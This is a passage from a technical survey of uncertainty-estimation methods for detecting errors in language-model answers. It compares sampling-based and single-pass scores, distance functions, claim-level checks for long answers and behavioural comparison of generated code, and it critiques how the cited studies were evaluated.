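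Agnimo and colleagues used short questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia pages. Their single-pass measures include claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which is meant to ignore uncertainty about wording. At each position, the program takes the ten most likely tokens, and an NLI model labels each one as agreeing with the chosen token, contradicting it or neither. If the probabilities of the agreeing tokens total 0.7 and those of the contradicting tokens total 0.2, the position scores 0.7/0.9, or 0.78. Multiplying the scores for all positions gives the confidence in the answer. In the version they ran, the NLI model compares isolated tokens instead of complete sentences, which is a coarse test.

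The table gives each method's average AUROC over three models. The degree-matrix score appears twice, once with the probability of entailment as the similarity and once with the absence of contradiction.

| Task | Degree matrix, entailment | Degree matrix, contradiction | MSP | CCP | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Long answers | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
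| Supplied documents | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Invented entities | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.70 |

On short answers, the VR-like score leads by 0.03, but only if it uses entailment. The models got 88% of these questions wrong, so the test mostly covers questions far beyond their knowledge, where their guesses should vary.

With a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, Li and colleagues found that perplexity beat lexical similarity and both versions of SelfCheckGPT on four of five question-answering datasets. On the fifth, it scored 0.01 below the best method.

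### Long answers, summaries and supplied documents

For long answers, Agnimo and colleagues asked for encyclopedic text and had a language model check each claim against Wikipedia. The degree-matrix score based on contradiction reached 0.65, as did LUQ, which averages entailment over pairs of samples. CCP reached 0.62. Under the quality measure, an answer scores higher for containing many supported claims as well as for avoiding unsupported ones, so these figures partly reflect how much correct information the model could produce.

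Every measure performs worse on summaries. Li and colleagues asked the four models for one-sentence summaries of news articles from XSum. The next table shows the results averaged over the models.

| Task | Lexical similarity | SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | SelfCheckGPT, NLI | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (eight datasets) | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Supplied documents | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
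| Summaries | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| School maths | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Science theorems | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

The NLI version of SelfCheckGPT performs best on summaries, but with a score of 0.63, it would still wrongly order more than a third of pairs made up of one correct and one incorrect summary.

These figures are also somewhat inflated. Li and colleagues use the test data to choose the direction of each score before computing its AUROC. They apparently pick whichever direction better separates right from wrong answers, since none of the hundreds of AUROCs in their main results is below 0.5. A score that rates correct answers as more uncertain then looks useful, although a user without labelled answers couldn't know to reverse it. Even a worthless score will have an average reported AUROC of 0.58 under this rule if chance moves its AUROC around 0.5 with a standard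 deviation of 0.1.

Choosing a score's direction afterwards matters for the row on supplied documents. Both Agnimo and colleagues and Li and colleagues used RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers based on passages, and descriptions of structured data, where any statement that the source doesn't support is an error, even if it is true. Agnimo and colleagues didn't choose the direction afterwards, and found that the degree-matrix score with entailment had an AUROC of only 0.29 for Mistral 7B, so disagreement between samples was a sign that the answer was faithful. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.71.

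The design of the test may partly explain this result. Agnimo and colleagues had to score existing responses that people had already annotated, and they drew new samples only for the measures that need them. MSP uses the probability of the annotated response, whereas the degree-matrix score compares the new samples with each other and does not use the annotated response. VRO would have been a fairer measure to compare with MSP.

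But ignoring the response should result in guessing, not a reversed order. The mixture of tasks could produce the reversal. If descriptions of structured data closely resemble each other and contain more errors than the other responses, the wrong answers will have the smaller distances. The bridge and tunnel example had the same problem, where variation in wording outweighed disagreement about a fact.

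The questions about invented entities show a similar pattern. A model passes by saying it doesn't know of the entity and fails by describing it. Lexical similarity had an AUROC of 0.33, so the samples tended to share fewer words on questions the model passed than on those it failed.

None of the four newer comparisons includes translation, so they do not test the lead that Huang and colleagues found for VRO on that task.

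### Mathematical and scientific reasoning

In two studies using school maths problems from GSM8K, a method that uses repeated samples did worse than a single-pass measure when the model gave a short answer, but better when it reasoned step by step. Hobelsberger and colleagues asked Llama 3.2 3B for a short final answer. MSP had an AUROC of 0.838, while CoCoA, which multiplies a single-pass measure by the distance from the samples, had 0.786. Li and colleagues told the same model to think step by step, and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT reached 0.826, compared with 0.685 for perplexity.

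A likely reason is that perplexity averages over all the tokens of the solution, so one doubtful multiplication barely affects it. Comparing several solutions can reveal that they end in different numbers. This advantage isn't stable, though, and with Qwen3 14B perplexity did better on GSM8K, with an AUROC of 0.737 compared with 0.537 for the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT.

Lexical similarity has the highest average for maths in the table, but only because of a single figure of 0.984 for Qwen3 14B on SVAMP, another set of school problems. If only GSM8K is used for that model, the average falls to 0.70, level with perplexity. On science theorems, the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT scores highest at 0.68, which is 0.09 above perplexity. The NLI version scores close to chance.

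### The case for single-pass measures

Those who favour single-pass measures argue that they rank answers about as well as repeated sampling does and need much less computation. Hobelsberger and colleagues call MSP a "dependable ranker" and note that computing it takes almost no work beyond generating the answer. Agnimo and colleagues recommend it as an efficient baseline wherever token probabilities are available.

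Li and colleagues timed the methods on up to 100 examples per dataset with Llama 3.2 3B. Perplexity took 4.5 seconds, and the scores that compare sampled texts took 435 to 444 seconds, almost 100 times as long. These times evidently leave out generating the served answer, which every method needs. Five extra answers took about 435 seconds, so one takes about 87, and including the served answer brings the totals to roughly 92 and 522 seconds. Sampling therefore takes nearly six times as long, as expected when generating six answers instead of one. The choice of distance function hardly affects the total time, because comparing the texts took only about 0.006 seconds per example with lexical similarity and 0.1 seconds with BERTScore.

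The extra samples may also add little information. Agnimo and colleagues measured how similarly the leading scores ranked the same answers. MSP, CCP and the MSP version of CoCoA had rank correlations of at least 0.78 with each other, although CoCoA uses ten samples and the other two use none. In the tests by Hobelsberger and colleagues, switching from MSP to CoCoA raised the AUROC by 0.014 on yes/no questions and 0.008 on SQuAD, left it unchanged on TriviaQA and lowered it by 0.052 on GSM8K.

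Sampling does better in some tests of calibration, which compare confidence with the share of answers that are right. On SQuAD, the average gap was 0.062 for CoCoA and 0.122 for MSP. Keeping only the TriviaQA answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy from 61% to 87% but discarded nearly half the answers. Hobelsberger and colleagues calculated these confidences by rescaling the raw scores using the lowest and highest values in the test set, so a threshold of 0.8 would correspond to a different raw score on another set of questions.

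Response length can account for part of MSP's performance. MSP adds up surprise over all tokens, so long answers tend to receive higher uncertainty. Perplexity uses the same probabilities but normalizes for length, which lowers the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.44 on supplied documents and from 0.67 to 0.43 on invented entities. Counting tokens alone gives 0.69 and 0.70, respectively. Longer responses in RAGTruth contain more errors. For Llama 2 13B, the share of responses with an unsupported statement rises from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest.

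Agnimo and colleagues checked whether MSP still worked among responses of similar length. For Mistral 7B, MSP and CCP both did, with AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth of the responses by length. For both Llama models, the two measures fell to around chance or below. Much of the advantage of single-pass measures on supplied documents therefore comes from tracking response length, at least with Llama 2.

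Other methods that use one answer did better than perplexity. SAPLMA trains a classifier on the model's internal activations, so it needs access to them and a set of answers labelled right or wrong. It averaged between 0.73 and 0.78 over the 17 datasets in *OpenHalDet*, more than any sampling score for the same model. Asking the model to grade its own answer takes one extra generation instead of five, and averaged 0.72 for Qwen3 8B and 0.71 for Qwen3 14B. A version of this method was no better than guessing for the older models that Agnimo and colleagues tested.

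### How temperature changes the ranking

The comparisons use temperatures of 0.7 and 1, and the difference can change more than the size of the scores. Consider two invented questions with one-token answers. On the first, the model gives 0.7 to one answer and spreads the other 0.3 evenly over 300 alternatives. On the second, it gives 0.6 to one answer and 0.4 to another. With a distance of 1 between different answers, the expected VR is:

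| Question | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One leading answer, 300 rare ones | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Two answers, 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Lowering the temperature almost eliminates the rare alternatives, because each is much less probable than the leading answer, and this reverses the order of the two questions. The change makes errors harder to detect if the model draws invented details from a long list of equally plausible options, as in the example of the bridge's opening year.

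Li and colleagues also restrict sampling with top-p, set to 0.9. At each step the decoder samples only from the most likely tokens, taking as many as it needs to reach a total probability of 0.9. If the model gives "1932" a probability of 0.92 and "1923" a probability of 0.08, "1923" can never appear, however many samples the program draws.

There is little direct evidence on which temperature suits VR. Hobelsberger and colleagues varied the temperature only for a method that asks the model to state its confidence. That method's AUROC generally rose as the temperature increased from the lowest values towards 0.7, but the best setting differed between datasets. *From Tokens to Semantics* tested sampling detectors at several temperatures and also found no setting that was best everywhere.

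### Sample count and beam search

Five samples give a rough estimate of the expected VR. If a model answers "1932" with probability 0.8 and "1923" with probability 0.2, the expected VR with the year-only distance is 0.32, but five samples can only give a VR of 0 (33% of runs), 0.4 (42%) or 0.6 (26%). Many questions on which the model is equally unsure will therefore receive very different scores. In this example, using ten samples reduces the standard deviation of VR from 0.24 to 0.16.

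Hobelsberger and colleagues used ten samples for CoCoA but only five for mean pairwise similarity, so CoCoA's better results on SQuAD and TriviaQA may be partly due to the larger number of samples. Whether the program requests the samples in one call or separately seems to matter less. On SQuAD, requesting five outputs in one call gave an AUROC of 0.739, against 0.758 for five separate calls, and the two methods gave the same result on TriviaQA.

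Beam search finds answers systematically instead of drawing them at random. The decoder keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each by one token, and retains the most probable results. It returns several different answers and the probability of each. In the example, a search that keeps two answers would always find both years. Weighting each year's distance from "1932" by its probability would give an expected distance of exactly 0.2, without random error or computation used on duplicates.

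In a December 2025 experiment with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, beam search gave a modest benefit. With one similarity function, it raised the mean PRR of a dissimilarity-based score from 0.567 to 0.598, which is about 7% of the distance to perfect rejection. But the most probable answers may be several wordings of one fact, and these could fill the beam before the search reaches a different year.

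### What commercial interfaces allow

Users of some commercial reasoning models, such as GPT-6 Astra, have no access to the temperature setting or token probabilities, so they can't use MSP, perplexity or CCP, regardless of cost. They also can't use beam search, which requires control of the decoder. They can only compare repeated answers or ask the model to grade its own answers.

A threshold from a study at temperature 1 has no clear meaning for such a model, so users would have to find their own by collecting answers they know to be right or wrong, and repeat this when the provider changes the model or its settings. Ou and colleagues found that larger models generally had lower uncertainty scores, so a threshold that works for a small model may flag almost nothing on a large one.

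Reasoning adds another source of variation. Ou and colleagues point out that different chains of reasoning can lead to different answers, or reach the same answer through inconsistent steps. Comparing only the final answers would miss the second case. Each new sample also repeats the reasoning, which can be far longer than the answer, so five extra samples of a one-line reply may take a lot of computation.

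### Why a win is hard to attribute

The measures in these comparisons usually differ in more than one respect. In *OpenHalDet*, the BERTScore version of SelfCheckGPT beats lexical similarity on questions by 0.02. It uses token vectors instead of shared words, compares the samples with the served answer instead of with each other, and works sentence by sentence. Any of these differences could have produced the gain, and one of them may have reduced it. Lexical similarity and MSP differ even more, because lexical similarity uses several texts and MSP uses the probabilities of a single text.

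CoCoA's definition uses the mean distance from the samples to the served answer, which is VRO. However, Agnimo and colleagues found that the code they ran averages over all pairs in the similarity matrix, which gives Rao's *Q*, so their results for CoCoA don't test VRO.

*OpenHalDet* lists length-normalised entropy as a sampling method, but for Qwen3 8B this score has exactly the same AUROC as perplexity on 13 of the 17 datasets. The code uses the probabilities of the single served answer when those of the samples are missing, which would explain the match. The results on those 13 datasets are therefore probably not based on samples.

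Choosing among variants after seeing the results gives a method a further advantage. In the tests by Agnimo and colleagues, the degree-matrix score leads on short answers with one similarity and on long answers with another. With entailment picked in advance, it would have scored 0.57 on the long answers and done worse than CCP. To measure what the distance function contributes, an experiment has to change only that function and keep the samples, the served answers and the averaging fixed.

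## Experiments that change only the distance function

When an experiment replaces only the distance function, any change in AUROC must come from that function. Such experiments can also test what a "finer" distance should mean. One distance can be finer than another because it gives degrees of difference instead of a yes or no, because it compares long answers claim by claim instead of as whole texts, or because it responds to the fact the question asks for instead of to topic or wording. In the bridge and tunnel example, only sensitivity to the fact would have helped, because cosine distance already gives degrees.

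### How common functions score pairs with known answers

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*. They argue that earlier work refined the summary but borrowed the distance function from other tasks. To show the consequences, they collected pairs of answers, mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, to search questions in the NQ-Open dataset.

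A language model made the contradictory pairs by replacing the key fact in a correct answer with a plausible wrong one. In one pair, the first sentence credits *The Origin of Species* to Charles Darwin and the second credits it to Alfred Wallace. For the equivalent pairs, the program paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest one, or a full sentence with the dataset's bare reference answer. The last column of the table gives the scores of an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained for the task.

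| Pairs | Similarity should be | Usual function | Mean similarity | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, key fact changed | Low | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Right and wrong answers with the same last four words | Low | Llama's internal vectors | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest correct answers | High | NLI model | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare reference answer | High | NLI model | 0.27 | 0.57 |
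| Full sentence and bare reference answer | High | Sentence encoder | 0.36 | 0.57 |

The sentence encoder shows the same reversal as the bridge and tunnel example, this time on answers from a real model. Changing the key fact in a sentence moves its embedding by a cosine distance of 0.09, while shortening a correct sentence to the bare answer moves it by 0.64, about seven times as far.

The NLI model has the opposite fault, giving low similarity scores to answers that agree. A score below 1 is sometimes reasonable, because a long answer may add a detail, such as a publication date, that the short one does not entail. But the 0.29 is an average over both directions, and it would be at least 0.5 if the model had reliably detected that the long answer entails the short one. *Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models through Multi-Dimensional Responses* (2025) gives a more extreme case,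 in which the question is how many students became heroes. One response says that "these three" did, another lists three names, and the NLI similarity between them is 0.015.

The figures of 0.91 and 0.29 come from different pairs, each chosen to expose the weakness of one function, so they don't show which function is better. Hoche and colleagues don't report how the NLI model scores the pairs with a changed fact.

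### Training an encoder to compare answers

Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B answers each of 3,160 NQ-Open questions ten times at temperature 1.
2. A larger language model marks each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the reference.
3. The program keeps the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each, it draws two right answers, *a* and *b*, and a wrong answer, *c*.
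4. Training adjusts a general sentence encoder, sentence-t5-large, to bring *a* and *b* together and push *c* away. The encoder reads the question along with each answer.

With *s* for cosine similarity, training minimises this loss:

$$\max\bigl(0,\; s(a,c)-s(a,b)+0.2\bigr)$$

If two right answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.91 to the wrong one, the loss is 0.16. The loss reaches zero once the first similarity exceeds the second by at least 0.2. The wrong answer usually shares the topic and much of the wording, so the encoder can lower the loss only by responding to the part that answers the question.

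Training never treats two wrong answers as a matching pair, because they may be wrong in different ways. The encoder might therefore learn to place wrong answers far apart even when they agree, and a score built on it would then detect something other than disagreement. Hoche and colleagues checked one question and found that two wordings of the claim that Madrid is the capital of France had a similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.975 for two wordings with Paris. This suggests that the encoder keeps wrong answers together when they agree, but a single question is weak evidence.

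The trained encoder is also faster. It processes each answer once, and the program then only computes cosines, while an NLI model must process the answers in pairs. The comparisons for one question take about 0.03 seconds instead of 1.1.

### The gain in error detection

To test the encoder on error detection, Hoche and colleagues put its similarities into existing scores and changed nothing else. They drew 20 samples per question at temperature 1 from three language models and three models that answer questions about images. None of the six models or six datasets was used to train the encoder. The table gives the AUROC for each dataset, averaged over three models. "Simple kernel entropy" is kernel language entropy computed directly from the matrix of cosine similarities divided by *N*.

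| Dataset | Discrete semantic entropy: NLI | Trained | Kernel language entropy: NLI | Trained | Simple kernel entropy: general encoder | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.583 | 0.840 | 0.747 | 0.855 | 0.785 | 0.852 |
| WebQuestions | 0.490 | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.739 | 0.554 | 0.741 |
| HotpotQA | 0.673 | 0.722 | 0.719 | 0.763 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
| OK-VQA (images) | 0.643 | 0.733 | 0.678 | 0.763 | 0.673 | 0.758 |
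| VizWiz (images) | 0.647 | 0.674 | 0.690 | 0.732 | 0.705 | 0.741 |
| AdVQA (images) | 0.637 | 0.663 | 0.675 | 0.683 | 0.651 | 0.694 |
| Mean | 0.612 | 0.724 | 0.677 | 0.756 | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The last two columns are the cleanest comparison, because they use the same encoder before and after training. Hoche and colleagues count improvements in 120 of 126 comparisons. Eighteen of these, including three of the six failures, use token entropy, which doesn't compare samples. Changing the distance function therefore helped in 105 of the other 108, although these are far from independent because the scores share the same answers. VR was not tested, but simple kernel entropy is closely related to it.

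Much of the gain may depend on how the models were prompted. With the NLI model, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.462 for Phi-3.5-mini on TriviaQA, worse than guessing. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 0.80 for the older Phi-3-mini on five sets of questions that included TriviaQA. They asked for answers "as briefly as possible", while Hoche and colleagues deliberately set no limit on length. The tests differ in other ways too, but the NLI model also handled answers of varying length badly in the labelled pairs. A user who can ask for short answers may get part of the benefit without a new encoder.

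The best evidence that sensitivity to facts matters comes from varying the wrong answers used in training. All four versions in the next table start from the same encoder, and the three trained versions use the same questions.

| Training of the encoder | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 0.679 |
| Matching right answers only | 0.650 |
| With answers to other questions as the contrast | 0.705 |
| With wrong answers to the same question as the contrast | 0.759 |

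An encoder can recognise an answer to another question from its topic alone. Replacing such answers with wrong answers to the same question raises the AUROC by a further 0.054, about two-thirds of the total gain. Leaving the question out of the encoder's input lowers the AUROC to 0.742, and starting from each of five other encoders gives values from 0.750 to 0.759.

Hoche and colleagues also looked at which tokens contribute most to the encoder's vector. In 232 correct TriviaQA answers from Mistral 7B, the token with the largest weight lay inside the reference answer 72% of the time, compared with an expected 3.9% for a random token.

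### Degrees of difference matter less than what they measure

The same results allow a rough test of graded distances. Kernel language entropy, which keeps the NLI model's probabilities, has a mean AUROC of 0.677, compared with 0.612 for discrete semantic entropy, which reduces the model's output to a yes or no. The two methods also summarize the distances differently, so we can't attribute the whole difference to grading.

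With the trained encoder, discrete semantic entropy needs a similarity cut-off above which two answers count as the same. Hoche and colleagues set it at 0.5 in advance, which gave an AUROC of 0.724. A cut-off of 0.3 would have lowered this to 0.656, and 0.7 would have raised it to 0.751, close to the 0.756 for kernel language entropy. Yes-or-no judgements can therefore work nearly as well as graded ones if the cut-off is right, but finding it requires labelled answers. The untrained encoder, which gives graded scores but mostly measures resemblance, reaches only 0.679.

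### Word overlap on summaries and translations

Outside question answering, a more sophisticated function doesn't always perform better. Nguyen and colleagues tried different similarity functions inside SNNE, the score based on near neighbours, using one small model, Phi-3-mini. They tested summarisation on news summaries and email subject lines, and translation into English on German and French sentences, and measured the results in PRR.

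| Task | Measure of quality | ROUGE-L | Entailment | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | ROUGE-L | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Summarisation | BERTScore | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Translation | ROUGE-L | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Translation | BERTScore | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

A weak encoder can't explain ROUGE-L's lead, since the encoder used ranked first on a public benchmark for embeddings. ROUGE-L has an unfair advantage as a distance function when the outputs are also graded with ROUGE-L, but it still leads on summaries when they are graded with BERTScore. On translation, the differences are mostly within the reported margins of 0.01 to 0.02. Both grades measure how closely an output resembles a reference text, and a summary with one wrong year can still score well. The experiment is therefore better evidence about predicting general quality than about finding small factual errors.

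Vashurin and colleagues compared four functions in their tests of CoCoA, including AlignScore, a model that judges whether one text supports another, and a cross-encoder, which reads two texts together and rates their similarity. The next table shows PRRs averaged over Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, for greedy answers and the version of CoCoA that uses the probability of the whole answer.

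| Dataset | ROUGE-L | NLI | AlignScore | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum (summaries) | 0.277 | 0.296 | 0.326 | 0.318 |
| French to English | 0.382 | 0.342 | 0.310 | 0.429 |
| German to English | 0.530 | 0.485 | 0.457 | 0.585 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 0.356 | 0.391 | 0.341 | 0.376 |
| TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.643 | 0.651 |
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.489 | 0.493 | 0.493 | 0.492 |

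The cross-encoder is best for translation and the NLI model for questions. AlignScore scores highest on summaries, where it is also the metric used to grade the outputs. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the NLI model averages 0.51 and the cross-encoder 0.43, but AlignScore scores highest if average entropy replaces the probability of the answer. The choice of function makes almost no difference on MMLU, probably because the answers are so short that any function can tell them apart. Differences elsewhere may also look smaller than they would for VRO alone, because CoCoA multiplies every distance by a factor that doesn't depend on the function.

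ROUGE-L ranks last on XSum here, although it ranked first on summarisation in the SNNE test. Vashurin and colleagues graded each summary by how well the source document supported it, while Nguyen and colleagues compared it with a reference summary. This could explain the change in rank, though the models and scores also differ.

The Jaccard coefficient, an even simpler function, can work well. It divides the number of words that two texts share by the number of distinct words across the two. Xiao and colleagues averaged it over samples and obtained an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA, 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.74 on Spider, where a model turns questions into database queries. Average token probability scored 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62. Answers on CoQA and TriviaQA were graded with ROUGE-L, which again favours word overlap, but on Spider a query counted as correct only if it returned the right result.

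Xiao and colleagues also compared how well the functions separate right answers from wrong ones on Natural Questions. With ROUGE-L, right answers were 0.233 closer to the other samples than wrong answers were, compared with 0.171 with sentence embeddings. But embeddings did slightly better in a test that also accounts for the spread of the values. With embeddings, groups had to contain about 4.6 questions for most of them to show a significant difference, compared with about 5.0 with ROUGE-L. A wider gap may therefore reflect only a function's scale, which AUROC ignores. *SIMBA UQ* (2025) found much the same calibration trends with Jaccard, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L, but all three count shared words.

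### Comparing long answers claim by claim

*Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) points out that a single score for a long answer can't show which of its claims are doubtful. Such a score may also be a poor measure of the answer as a whole. *LUQ* splits each response into sentences and checks whether the other responses support them. On biographies written by six models from 2023, its uncertainty score had an average Pearson correlation of −0.73 with factual accuracy. The correlation was −0.57 for lexical similarity and −0.40 for the degree-matrix score, which applies an NLI model to whole responses. Using an NLI model on whole biographies can therefore work worse than counting shared words. *LUQ* also differs from the degree-matrix score in its NLI model and formula, so splitting responses into sentences may not explain the entire gain.

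Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, ran a broader comparison. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, for 500 biographies and for facts about 400 topics in science and geography. Each model wrote one response to check and ten samples. In their simplest method, a language model splits the response into claims, about 25 on average, and an NLI model estimates whether each sample entails each claim. The confidence in a claim *k* is the average over the *m* samples:

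$$C(k)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}P(y_j\text{ entails }k)$$

VRO for a single claim is one minus this confidence. Comparing each claim in a response with the ten samples takes about 250 comparisons. Splitting the samples into claims as well, and comparing each claim in the response with each claim in the samples, would take about 6,250, which Bouchard and colleagues found too computationally demanding.

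The next table shows the average AUROC over the five models for the best version of each method at detecting unsupported claims or sentences. The graph method links each claim to the responses that entail it and scores the claim by its position in the graph. The question method, adapted from Farquhar and colleagues, turns each claim into a question and compares the model's answers.

| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
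|---|---|---|
| Claims, entailment | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claims, graph | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Claims, questions | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Sentences, entailment | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Smaller units aren't always better. Bouchard and colleagues attribute the weak results of the question method to claims being too small to turn into good questions. For example, a language model might turn the claim that the comedian Katherine Ryan was an actor into a question about her profession. She has several, so different answers can all be right.

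Claims and sentences are also different targets, because one unsupported detail can make a whole sentence incorrect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 72% of the claims in biographies were correct but only 46% of the sentences. Scores for whole responses allow a fairer comparison between claims and full texts. On biographies, the average claim confidence from entailment had a mean correlation of 0.67 with factual accuracy, while comparing whole responses gave 0.59 with BERTScore and 0.50 with embedding cosine similarity. BERTScore's good result makes sense because it matches the texts token by token before averaging.

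One part of the experiment uses the same claims and samples and changes only the formula applied to the NLI model's output. Using the probability of entailment gave the 0.67. Leaving out the neutral class, as *LUQ* and the NLI version of SelfCheckGPT do, gave 0.58, and using the absence of contradiction gave 0.47. When a sample doesn't mention a claim, only the entailment formula reliably counts the omission against the claim. Omission seems to be useful evidence on biographies, because other samples are more likely to omit an invented detail than to contradict it.

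The advantage was less consistent on science and geography. The models' best correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.62, compared with 0.60 to 0.74 for biographies. For whole responses, checking for the absence of contradiction now worked better than checking for entailment, and for GPT-4o mini it gave the best score of any method.

Bouchard and colleagues also tried scoring a response by its least certain claim, which resembles Rao's all-or-nothing function. This lowered the correlation with accuracy by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. The test measured the average accuracy of a response, so the rule can still suit a user who wants to catch any unsupported claim.

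Claim scores can also be used to edit an answer. Removing the less certain half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%. Taking more than five samples helped little in this study. However, *IUQ* (2026), another method for long answers, reports that more samples made its claim scores more accurate.

### Why better judgements of pairs may not help

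Making the distance function much better at judging pairs can leave error detection almost unchanged. On AdVQA, the trained encoder was far better than the NLI model on the labelled pairs, but replacing the NLI model with it lowered the error-detection score of one version of kernel language entropy from 0.688 to 0.684.

One reason is that random mistakes partly cancel. Suppose that a function returns only "same" or "different" and is wrong on a share *ε* of pairs, chosen at random. If a share *φ* of the pairs truly disagree, the expected score is:

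$$\varepsilon(1-\varphi)+(1-\varepsilon)\varphi=\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\varphi$$

As long as *ε* is below one half, this rises with *φ*, so the questions keep their order on average. Removing the mistakes would reduce the noise but wouldn't change that order. Mistakes that fall mainly on one kind of question do more damage. In the next example, two questions have the same number of pairs. The samples for the question answered correctly all agree, and 40% of pairs disagree for the question answered incorrectly.

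| Function | Pairs judged correctly | Score, right answer | Score, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errs at random on 30% of pairs | 70% | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Errs on half the pairs for the right answer only | 75% | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The second function classifies more pairs correctly but ranks the questions in the wrong order. An NLI model could do this if the right answer varied in length while the wrong answer was always the same short sentence. Likewise, word overlap can rank questions well when wording varies about equally on every question.

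The labelled pairs may also differ from the pairs that sampling produces. A language model wrote the contradictory sentences under instructions to change only the key fact, whereas two real samples that disagree usually differ in wording as well. Real samples may also be nearly identical, which leaves little disagreement for even a much stronger NLI model to detect.

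## Code generation: comparing programs by what they do

A distance function for text has to estimate whether two answers agree, but a computer can check whether two programs agree by running both on the same inputs and comparing the results. Suppose a model must write a function that counts the numbers in a list that are below a limit, and one sample contains the line `return sum(x < limit for x in numbers)`. A second sample differs only in the names of its three variables. A third uses `<=` instead of `<`, so it wrongly counts numbers equal to the limit too.

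| Numbers | Limit | Original | Renamed variables | `<=` for `<` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 9 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2, 5, 9 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 7, 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| none | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming the variables replaces four of the line's eleven tokens, a ROUGE-L distance of 0.36, but changes none of the results. Changing the comparison sign replaces one token, a distance of 0.09, but changes two of the five results. Behavioural distance, the share of inputs on which two programs give different results, is therefore 0 for the renamed version and 0.4 for the faulty one, the opposite order from ROUGE-L. The faulty version's behavioural distance depends on the inputs, however, and would also have been 0 if no list had contained a number equal to its limit.

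### Symbolic execution

Symbolic execution can find a difference without relying on a lucky choice of inputs. It runs a program with unknowns in place of values and records the condition for each path through the code. For a list with one number *x*, the original function returns 1 if *x* < limit and the faulty one returns 1 if *x* ≤ limit. A solver then searches for values that give different results and finds *x* = limit.

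Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, used this technique to compute semantic entropy for programs. They sampled five programs per problem, compared every pair, and grouped programs when the search found no difference between them. No algorithm can decide in every case whether two programs always produce the same output, so they stopped the search after ten seconds per pair and counted the two programs as equal if it had found no difference by then.

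On easy problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest tasks, this entropy had a Pearson correlation of −0.56 with the share of tests that a GPT-3.5 model's program passed. Semantic entropy with its original text classifier had a correlation of only −0.04. For CodeGen, an older open model, the correlation with this entropy was weaker, at −0.24. Giving every sample equal weight, which requires no token probabilities, changed the correlations to −0.51 for GPT-3.5 and −0.31 for CodeGen.

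Token probabilities are hard to use for programs of around 200 tokens because the probability of a whole program is often too small for the computer to represent. Normalizing for length avoids this but can produce odd weights. In one example, CodeGen wrote three wrong programs that all behaved differently, and their normalized probabilities were 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The usual entropy formula would give about 0.002 with base-10 logarithms, making the model seem nearly certain. Sharma and David instead add up −log *P*(*c*) without weighting it by *P*(*c*), which gives 7.4.

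They also tested a policy of withholding programs with high entropy, and report that wrong programs were accepted in 0.01% of cases. That figure is probably the fraction 0.01, or about 1%, with a percent sign added by mistake. The dataset had 831 problems, so even one wrong program would be at least 0.12%. The other reported shares, 81.2% correct decisions and 17.5% good programs withheld, leave about 1.3% for wrong programs accepted.

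### Random inputs and the incoherence measure

*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) runs the programs on random inputs instead. Its measure, incoherence, is the probability that two independently sampled programs give different results on a random input. Its software is called DiffTrust, and later work also uses that name for the measure.

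Incoherence comes with a guarantee. Let *E* be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong result on a random input, and *I* the incoherence. Then:

$$I\le 2E$$

If two programs give different results on an input, at least one of them is wrong. The chance that two programs disagree, *I*, is therefore at most twice the chance that a single program is wrong, *E*. For example, if a model writes a correct program with probability 0.9 and otherwise always writes the same program, which is wrong on every input, *E* is 0.1 and *I* is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, just under the limit of 0.2. A low *I* does not guarantee a low *E*, because *I* is zero when every sample has the same fault.

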